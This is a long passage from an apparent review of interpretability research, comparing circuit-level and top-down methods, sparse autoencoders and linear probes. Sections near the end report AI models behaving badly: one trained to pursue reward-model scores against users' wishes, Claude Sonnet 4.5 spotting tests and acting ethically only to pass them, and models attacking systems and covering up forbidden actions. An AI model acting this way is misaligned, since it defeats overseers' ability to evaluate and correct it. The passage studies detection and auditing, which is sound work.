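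Working from the network's parts, they listed circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation consistent with its inputs, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Working from the algorithm, they took two candidates and looked for groups of neurons that matched their variables with perfect IIA. They found 159 matches, with some for each algorithm.

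The problem became worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Starting from algorithms produced exactly one match in fewer than 2% of the networks, and starting from circuits produced exactly one in none of them.

These counts include cases where the same algorithm matches different neurons, which is a smaller disagreement than when the algorithms themselves differ. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few chances to detect a wrong explanation. Richer tasks may have fewer valid explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, but only up to about four operations. A larger network that distinguished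 handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and one extra node may not be a good reason to reject a different account. Researchers may not need a unique explanation at all. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a model, any explanation that does so reliably may be enough. This is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model is lying, because two accounts could make the same predictions on every test so far but different ones for the next unusual prompt.

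### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps of the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions and with no limit on the map, one can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it.

The main assumption is that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations. The activations then identify the input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. For any swap, the map can compute the algorithm's answer and return an activation that makes the network give that answer. This relies on another assumption, that every answer has some activation that produces it. The network never has to compute the algorithm's variables, because the map does.

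The proof shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn them. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the Mary and John task. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, untrained models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. Trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters also matched the algorithm fairly well, though they had never learned the task. The proof applies only to networks that can do the task, so the evidence for these cases is purely experimental.

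Flexible maps did not always succeed. One algorithm for a different task stayed near 50%, apparently because the map was too small to learn it, and the search failed on one of five versions of the largest Pythia model.

Their clearest demonstration uses networks whose algorithm they knew. They trained one network to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", with "a and b" and "b and c" as its intermediate variables. This formula is equivalent to "b and (a or c)", which served as the wrong algorithm. With rotations, the correct algorithm scored perfectly and the wrong one about 0.75. With a flexible map, the difference almost disappeared. Training a network to use the second form instead gave similar results, with the wrong algorithm scoring about 0.65 with rotations and perfectly with a flexible map.

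### Simple maps and new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps such as rotations. This worked when the researchers knew the right answer, and in the largest Pythia model the linear score roughly followed the model's ability as it learned the task. However, this restriction assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. If it does not, a linear search may miss a real variable, but allowing more flexible maps risks finding one that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

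Another reply is to test the map on inputs that differ more from its training data. Geiger and colleagues argue that the question of which maps to allow is best explored together with generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. Their flexible maps had worked on new sentences, but those sentences used names from the training data. With entirely new names, the maps could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained model, but they still matched it perfectly to the trained one.

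Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal when a map has learned the task by itself, but it may be less useful for choosing between two accounts of a trained network. In the "(a and b) or (b and c)" experiment, the wrong algorithm scored well on examples the map had not seen, although these were of the same kind as the training examples.

### Parasite features

Linear maps can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions into a variable the model does not have. Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and no later part of the model uses it. The second controls the verb, which is plural if the coordinate is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so their second coordinate is negative, and their activations are (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman".

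A researcher now tests the absurd hypothesis that nouns for women take plural verbs by swapping the component along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Copying it from "woman" to "man" adds (1, 1), giving (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. Copying it from "man" to "woman" gives (0, −1.5), and the verb stays singular. Both results fit the hypothesis, even though the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

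They found such a feature in Pythia-1b. Rotations alone could not produce it consistently, but a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates could. They also tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition. Swapping the feature they found could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, the result without the carry. But removing the feature's two dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly depended on them. This is strong evidence against the feature, though not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still represent the carry in some other way.

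Researchers had already disagreed about whether such swaps are misleading. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can combine a direction the model ignores with one that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction does not by itself make an explanation wrong. The new examples are harder to defend because they join unrelated concepts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises the related concern that interventions can create activations the model would not normally produce. A researcher who finds a high IIA should therefore also remove the supposed variable and check whether the model gets worse at the task.

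### Claims that need no unique explanation

Researchers can also make narrower claims. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested statements such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer", meaning that swapping those heads succeeds at a rate above a chosen threshold. Such a claim can be true even if several sets meet the threshold. They calculated how many interventions it takes to establish a claim at a given error rate. This number grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold, so a set that beats the threshold by two percentage points needs roughly 25 times as many interventions as one that beats it by ten. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters.

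They also found less ambiguity in language models than one might expect from the XOR networks. In five models with GPT-2's architecture, they checked every pair of the 144 heads on the Mary and John task, and exactly one pair was sufficient in each model. The result depends on the threshold for sufficiency, as some of the models needed three heads at a threshold of 95%. The result also applies only to the smallest sets of whole heads.

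*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits made of individual neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Researchers who explain an answer with a single circuit therefore have more reason to look for others when the model is unsure.

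## Arguments that top-down analysis is more tractable

A method is tractable if researchers can get useful answers from it with the time, people and computing power they have. Supporters of top-down analysis argue that it is the more tractable approach for large models. Their arguments range from general observations about complex systems to mathematical proofs, and some also count against top-down analysis.

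### More is different

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist P. W. Anderson argued that knowing the laws governing a system's smallest parts does not let anyone work out how the whole will behave. Zou and colleagues apply this to neural networks. Dan Hendrycks, one of their co-authors, develops the argument in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025):

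1. A large network is a complex system, with a huge number of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections.
2. Complex systems have properties that small groups of their parts lack, and scientists find general rules by studying these. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the air, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.
3. Researchers should therefore start at the level where general rules hold, as the physicist Murray Gell-Mann recommended. In a network, that level is the pattern of activity across many neurons.

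The last step of this argument is the weakest. Anderson and Gell-Mann give a reason to look for the right level, but no way to identify it. Bottom-up researchers also work above the lowest level, since neurons, features and attention heads each combine many weights. Weather forecasting partly supports their approach, because forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells, calculate how each affects its neighbours, and build up to a storm from there.

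Ignoring single molecules is also safe only because their motions average out. The effects of a trained network's parts may not, since a single part may have a specific job. For example, in the two-layer model with an induction circuit, the induction head cannot find its target without the previous-token head.

Neuroscientists have had some success studying the brain at a higher level. Vilas and colleagues describe how researchers, who had long thought that the brain must divide speech into segments, made progress on how it does this by studying rhythms in the activity of whole groups of neurons instead of the wiring between them. But these researchers already had a specific computation in mind, which helped them choose the level to study.

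### A paragraph about a terabyte

Hendrycks also argues from the sheer size of a model:

1. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. People can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte, or about a billionth as much.
2. An explanation that short must leave nearly everything out. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably replace the model with something much simpler.
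3. What it leaves out will include the rare cases that follow no simple rule, and these are often where the risks are.
4. So a mechanistic explanation short enough to grasp will fail where safety researchers most need it.

He cites a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. He also describes a 2021 study of the language model BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated one neuron shared a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when the researchers switched to a different dataset.

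This argument counts at least as much against top-down summaries. A reading vector for a layer with 5,000 dimensions takes up only 10 kilobytes at two bytes per number, and the label "honesty" is only seven letters long. Such summaries also miss unusual cases. For instance, the truth probes of Ying and colleagues did little better than guessing when a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user.

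A top-down researcher could reply that a lie detector only has to flag possible lies, so nobody needs to keep an account of the whole model in mind. That is fair, but bottom-up researchers can also limit their aims. They can explain a single answer, or store descriptions of a million neurons on a computer and look up the few they need.

A short explanation can also describe how a model uses its knowledge without repeating that knowledge. For example, "It finds the state, then looks up the capital" covers all fifty capitals. But that explanation wouldn't reveal that the model had one of them wrong, so the point about rare cases still holds. The argument is a good reason to distrust any short account of a whole model, but it isn't a reason to prefer either approach.

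### Removing whole layers

Zou and colleagues' next argument concerns what happens when researchers delete part of a network:

1. If a network works purely through circuits, deleting a layer should break every circuit that passes through it.
2. In 2016, Andreas Veit and colleagues removed entire layers from residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, as in a transformer. The networks were surprisingly robust. Later studies found similar properties in language models.
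3. So a purely circuit-based account cannot be right, and people are unlikely ever to explain these networks fully in terms of circuits.

Zou and colleagues think the evidence better fits iterative refinement, in which each layer slightly improves an estimate the network already has. Suppose four layers add 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to the score for "Austin", and any total above 2.5 makes it the network's answer. Deleting any one layer leaves at least 3, so the answer stays the same. In a chain, where the second layer depends on the first one's result, deleting the first would ruin the answer.

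Deleting a layer removes its contribution to the residual stream, but computations that don't depend on that contribution continue. The average loss over ordinary text could therefore be small even if the network had lost a particular skill.

Robustness can also come from spare circuits. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) describes networks in which many circuits support the same behaviour and one can take over when another breaks. A circuit-based explanation is compatible with this but has to include the spares. Spare circuits also make bottom-up work harder because, as with patching, changing one circuit may have no visible effect.

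Top-down researchers have the same difficulty when they remove a direction to see whether the model gets worse. The deletion studies mainly show that removing a part is an unreliable way to learn what it does.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

The most precise argument comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem requires. The argument is that bottom-up work will not scale because researchers need to find circuits, and no efficient method can find them in every network. Trying every set of neurons is infeasible, since even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets.

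In this theory, a method is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found an efficient method for any "NP-hard" problem, and none exists if P ≠ NP, a conjecture that most experts believe. An NP-hard problem is "NP-complete" if a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

Adolfi and colleagues worked out where many kinds of circuit search fall. They studied MLPs rather than whole transformers:

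| What the researcher wants to find | For known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of neurons that reproduces the behaviour on its own | NP-complete | In a class thought to be harder than NP |
| A small set whose removal changes the behaviour | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that transfers a behaviour when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps with every circuit for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
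| A circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not another | Polynomial time | Unknown |

The difficulty remains even when the network is shallow. It also remains when a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable, since Adolfi and colleagues ruled out five kinds of approximation for the main circuit searches. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) had already proved something similar for models of biological circuits. Finding the smallest set of neurons sufficient for a behaviour, even approximately, is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

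The basic proof turns a known puzzle into a network. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

The same puzzle with three people can be turned into a network. An input neuron switches on one neuron for each person. Each friendship also has a neuron, which fires only if both friends' neurons are on, and an output neuron fires only if at least three friendship neurons do. A circuit that makes the output fire needs the input neuron, the output neuron, three friendship neurons and a neuron for everyone in those friendships. That comes to eight neurons only if the three friendships link the same three people. An efficient way to find small circuits would therefore also be an efficient way to find groups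 of friends.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The friendship network also shows why a proof like this is weak evidence about typical cases. If P ≠ NP, the proof rules out a method that is fast on every network, including networks designed to encode a puzzle, which training might never produce. SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, is also NP-complete, yet programs solve many practical cases well. Adolfi and colleagues prove that some circuit searches for known inputs can be translated efficiently into SAT, so researchers could try SAT programs on these searches.

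Adolfi and colleagues defend studying the worst case by arguing that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume anything better. They add that existing search methods often find circuits that don't match the model or contain unnecessary parts, and they think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks don't have a structure that makes the search easy. These failures are a reason for caution, but a better search method might succeed where existing ones fail.

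Larger units also make some searches feasible. He, Wu and colleagues could check every pair of heads in their GPT-2 models because 144 heads make only 10,296 pairs. Researchers can also use an automated method that removes a component whenever doing so has little effect on behaviour. It probably cannot guarantee the smallest circuit, but Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding circuits like those in the fifth row of the table.

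The proofs do not compare circuit discovery with top-down analysis. Finding a direction by difference of means is quick, but it is an easier problem, much like the one in the table's last row. A top-down search for the smallest set of directions that could produce a behaviour would presumably be difficult too.

### The refuted hypothesis

Many hardness results elsewhere in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis stated that solving 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which each clause has three variables or their negations, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains OpenAI's faster algorithm, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

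This does not overturn Adolfi and colleagues' results, which generally rest on two other conjectures. One is P ≠ NP, which was still open in early December 2026. The other is FPT ≠ W[1], the conjecture that some problems stay hard even when a particular quantity, such as the size of the group of friends, is small. It supports the claim that keeping a network shallow doesn't help.

The second conjecture, however, has lost some support. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that searching for a group of *k* friends would take so long that FPT ≠ W[1], but the hypothesis has failed. As Computational Complexity points out, its consequences could still be true.

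The new algorithm also won't make circuits easy to find. For *n* variables, its running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). With a million variables, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constants, the exponent is about 970,000, compared with a million for brute-force search. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL, a method used in practice to solve SAT problems.

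### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether the standard methods of neuroscience could explain a system that people already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. If the methods could not recover the design of a chip with a few thousand transistors, they would be unlikely to explain a brain. The same argument applies to bottom-up methods for neural networks.

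"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running video games. Removing transistors one at a time revealed some that only one game needed. Calling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because each does a simple job that many programs could use. Other analyses found plenty of structure in the chip's activity without revealing how it processes information.

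This is a good warning against inferring what a part does from what breaks without it. But Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns across all the transistors at once, which is closer to top-down analysis, and that did not recover the design either. Researchers who study neural networks have stronger tests. In an interchange intervention, for example, they predict the exact output a swap should produce, whereas Jonas and Kording's removals only showed whether a game still ran.

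Vilas and colleagues recommend testing interpretability methods this way, on systems whose design is already known. A simpler check is whether a method gives a different answer for a broken network. Hendrycks describes a 2020 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. The maps barely changed when the researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. He includes this in his case against mechanistic interpretability, but saliency maps don't identify neurons or circuits, so their failure is only weak evidence against bottom-up work.

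### What top-down researchers can miss

Top-down researchers usually find only what they thought to look for. They start from a list of concepts, and the list may omit a dangerous tendency that the model has. Davies and Khakzar point out that some circuit research has the same limitation. To handle large language models, researchers often test an algorithm they specified in advance, so they generally can't discover one that nobody has proposed. Some of the gain in tractability therefore comes from giving up the chance to find something unexpected.

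A direction may also capture a concept only roughly. For example, a direction that separates pictures of cats and dogs from pictures of inanimate objects might represent "animal" or just the backgrounds of the photographs. Vilas and colleagues use a similar example to warn against inferring an interesting ability from behaviour alone.

Finding where a model holds information doesn't tell researchers how the model uses it. Vilas and colleagues cite a study of GPT models in which researchers could locate a component that carried a fact, but changing that component was not necessarily an effective way to edit the fact. They suggest that a step-by-step account of how the model recalls facts might have led to better predictions.

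Neuroscientists have been disappointed by both approaches. On the bottom-up side, some hoped that a detailed map of the brain's connections would explain how it thinks. Vilas and colleagues report the view that such projects "overpromised and underdelivered". This was partly because a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one mental ability, and partly because researchers still needed assumptions to decide where to look.

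Research on speech gives some support to starting from the top. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood each part's role better only after proposing the steps of the computation. Even so, Vilas and colleagues say that people overstated the promise of top-down work too. They recommend pursuing both approaches at once, so that a proposed algorithm narrows the search for parts and knowledge of the parts rules out some algorithms. This seems to be the most useful lesson from neuroscience.

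### AI agents and the cost of studying neurons

Zou and colleagues objected in 2023 that finding circuits took considerable manual effort. AI agents have since weakened that objection. In the Goodfire study by Tigges and colleagues, agents ran experiments on neurons and described what the neurons did. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, such descriptions could cover a large part of a model.

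Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million MLP neurons. At ten minutes per neuron, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 110 years to study them all. Ten thousand agents working in parallel at the same pace would finish in under a day. The total work grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

The same model has nearly 900 billion pairs of neurons, so examining every pair would take those agents about 1,700 years at ten minutes per pair. They could skip most pairs by following the strongest connections, but they would then need a reliable way to decide which pairs to skip. These agents therefore help much more with describing neurons than with finding the circuits they form.

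Somebody also has to check the descriptions. Agents also reduce the labor of top-down work. Automated systems already write the contrasting examples for persona vectors, and they could test thousands of concepts where a person would test a few dozen.

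## Tests that set the two approaches against each other

In 2025, several research groups compared SAEs and top-down methods on the same tasks. The top-down researcher collects examples of a concept and computes a direction from them, while the SAE user picks features from a dictionary trained with no particular concept in mind. Both methods produce directions in activation space, so the tests compare where the methods start more than the size of the units they use. The tests also leave out circuits, so at most they can show whether bottom-up researchers have a useful list of parts.

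### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more than ten methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. It tested two layers in each model and sampled 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each layer. The concepts came from the labels in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models, so each concept already had an SAE feature with a matching label.

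The other methods learned each concept from 144 short examples, half of which contained it. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote the examples containing the concept for less than $0.00006 each. The labelled data for a concept therefore cost less than a cent, so it is hard to argue that SAEs save much by not needing labels.

In the detection test, each method had to classify texts by whether they contained the concept. The test included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. If the concept were river banks, for example, a difficult negative might be a text about a savings bank.

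For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while Wu and colleagues pushed it towards the concept. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent answer that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question might get 2, 0 and 2, which gives a score of 0, although the ordinary average is 1.33. An answer with 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. This matters because strong steering often produces the concept at the expense of everything else.

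Difference of means, a top-down method, was among the best at detection, and it beat SAEs at both detection and steering. But the best way to steer was to ask for the concept in the prompt, followed by fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights). Among methods that work on activations, only ReFT-r1, a new top-down method by Wu and colleagues, could compete with these two. It uses labelled examples to learn a single direction for both detection and steering.

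AxBench put LAT, a top-down method, at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues' version pairs examples at random, so in about half of the pairs, both examples contain the concept or both lack it. AxBench therefore does not test LAT with the matched pairs that Zou and colleagues used for the concept of honesty.

Taking the concepts from SAE labels can lower SAEs' scores, although it seems to give them an advantage. Suppose the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" responds to any large bridge. Other methods learn from examples that match the label, so they can pass a test that the SAE fails. A low score could mean that the dictionary lacks a good direction, or only that the label is on the wrong feature.

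In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal. They used supervision to select and label SAE features, which then steered almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights. This suggests that poor labeling and selection caused much of the original failure. They also found that an SAE may not need to keep the number of active features very low to steer well, though an earlier study had found that this helped.

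The rebuttal doesn't reverse the whole result, because prompting also beat fine-tuning in the original study. Supervised selection also gives up part of what made SAEs attractive, since a researcher who already has labelled examples of a concept could quickly compute a difference of means from them without training a dictionary.

### Harmful requests in disguise

Google DeepMind's researchers had reason to expect SAE-based probes to outperform ordinary linear probes at detection on unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary probe can use every dimension of an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. A probe limited to a few readable SAE features should be less likely to do this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test of this idea in March 2025.

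The test used probes on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark with ordinary requests from the dataset used to train Alpaca. Some of the harmful requests were disguised with jailbreaks. Other prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and included jailbreaks and innocent tasks absent from the training set, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

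The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

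The SAE's reconstruction also lost useful information, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the loss. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction instead of the real activations, its score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on the new kinds, about 27 times as much.

The linear probe's score was so close to perfect that no method could have beaten it by a meaningful amount. Smith and colleagues would have found even a near-tie encouraging if the SAE had reached it in a different way, but the SAE probes did not come that close.

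Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The SAE may have missed the relevant features or learned them badly. Accidental patterns may also have their own features, in which case limiting a probe to a few features wouldn't necessarily stop it from using them. They suspect a mixture of these and are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should win this test. This means a dictionary could describe a model's own concepts perfectly and still be poor at detecting a category that people defined.

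Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for an advantage from SAEs across many more datasets, focusing on conditions that make ordinary probes hard to train, such as too few examples, wrong labels, or test data from a different source. SAE probes won on some datasets. But with so many datasets, some wins will come from luck, and a win helps in practice only if a researcher can tell in advance when to use an SAE. The team therefore compared a toolkit of ordinary methods with the same toolkit plus SAEs. The larger toolkit did not consistently do better.

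*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that newer SAEs reconstruct activations better for the same number of active features, but warns that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness on other tasks.

The results from other groups mostly agree. According to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI for deception, found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology when they used each feature's highest value in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues could not get a systematic advantage from this method over probes that learn which tokens to attend to. SAEs did well at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (compact search patterns) in code, but Smith and colleagues consider that task rather niche.

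Shone and Dunlap's 2026 result with neurons fits the same pattern, since trained classifiers usually did better. The evidence for top-down detection is strong when the target is known and at least a modest number of examples is available, and the 2026 results haven't overturned it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

A developer can't train a probe for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran Anthropic's auditing game, which comes closer to this situation. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted reward models, the systems that score answers during training, would score highly, even when users would not want it. For instance, the model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong.

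Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find it.

The game shows that investigators can find a planted objective when they have enough access, and it suggests that talking to the model may not be enough. It is much weaker evidence about SAEs in particular, because the successful teams had both the model's internals and its training data, and four teams are too few to separate their effects. In follow-up work on the same model, semantic search, which ranks texts by how close they are in meaning to a query, was a good baseline for the SAE-based method. But an investigator still has to think of a query, so search is less of a substitute when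 nobody has a suspicion to start from.

SAEs have also revealed dataset flaws that their users were not looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating their harmful and harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. They fixed this before the main comparison, so the SAE may have contributed to the excellent result of the linear probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a single feature that predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the dataset's official labels, because many of those labels were wrong.

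But researchers could often make the same discoveries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in datasets by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest. In a well-known demonstration, researchers used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well.

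The SAE still did the job, but a strong baseline like this shows that the job was easier than it had seemed. The SAE's success is therefore weaker evidence that SAEs reveal something other methods cannot. The baseline may also mean that fewer tasks require inspecting a model's internals. AxBench raises the same concern for top-down researchers, since prompting beat their steering vectors.

Bottom-up methods are not the only ones that can discover unsuspected behaviour. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which describe whole activations, helped expose the mistranslated examples in Claude's training data. Both small units and descriptions of whole activations let researchers start without a hypothesis, which is probably why they help find such behaviour.

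### Three laboratories change their plans

Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritising fundamental SAE research in March 2025. Smith and colleagues say their own result was disheartening but would not have been enough by itself to prompt the decision. They also considered other groups' poor results in probing, steering and "unlearning" (making a model forget selected knowledge). They did not expect SAEs and related tools, including transcoders, to transform interpretability soon, if ever. However, they kept SAEs as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour and did not say that everyone else should stop researching them.

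In December 2025 the team announced a broader change, from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability" (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). They start from a real goal, such as detecting a model that deceives its developers, and choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. They then try simple methods before complicated ones.

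When Anthropic researchers audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misbehaviour in the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed out that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

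Steering may also do something here that prompting can't. AxBench measured whether a model would mention a concept, which models usually do if asked. But telling a model that it is not in a test could easily make it more suspicious.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into readable components and describing how those components interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this aim changed substantially over the preceding year. The team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and it is also studying model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

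Lindsey's reasons mostly concern developments in the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If developers can catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, they have more reason to monitor its activations. Claude and other AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

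Continuous monitoring and incident investigation probably call for different tools. A monitor needs to detect known kinds of problems using little compute, and linear probes have done well at that. Someone tracing the cause of an incident may not know which concept to look for, so an SAE, an attribution graph or a written description of the activations could be more useful.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced assessments by four outside organisations. One is Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to help monitor, debug and align training runs, according to terms that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks much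 like contract work. He also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's interest in Goodfire began in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI staff were struggling to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The possible price of more than $5 billion shows that OpenAI wanted help badly, but it isn't evidence that neurons are the right unit or that Goodfire's methods will find the causes of such breaches.

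### Useful soon or fully understood one day

Researchers making these decisions may doubt that a method will help with the problems they face this year, or they may doubt that anyone will ever fully understand a large network. The comparisons with probes are evidence about the first doubt but bear only indirectly on the second, because SAEs could fail because they are a poor tool even if the network can be fully understood.

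Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him. The team's more cautious December 2025 statement describes near-complete reverse engineering as far out of reach, but does not rule it out with more time and investment or call for such work to stop.

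Lindsey's stated reasons for not pursuing full understanding are mainly about urgency. A team could believe that full understanding is possible and still put it aside because models are being used now and the full account might take too long. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without training a second network first. On his view, disappointing SAE results are no reason to give up on bottom-up work.

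The practical objection remains despite his optimism. A researcher could label every neuron correctly and still find that a linear probe, trained in minutes, detects harmful requests better than the labeled neurons do.

### Rewarding the score instead of the explanation

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay on a personal blog, criticizes pragmatic interpretability. It argues that researchers cannot pursue both understanding and success on proxy tasks, because the measurable goal eventually displaces the other. If subtracting a vector improves the score, researchers have little incentive to find out why. The essay advises them to commit to one aim. It says natural language autoencoders fail at both, since users can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may be invented.

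The example is a little unfair, because those descriptions helped expose the faulty training data, but the worry behind it is reasonable. The first probe in the secret-number game failed whenever the model lied, yet it would have looked excellent if Jayabahu had tested it only on conversations with allies.

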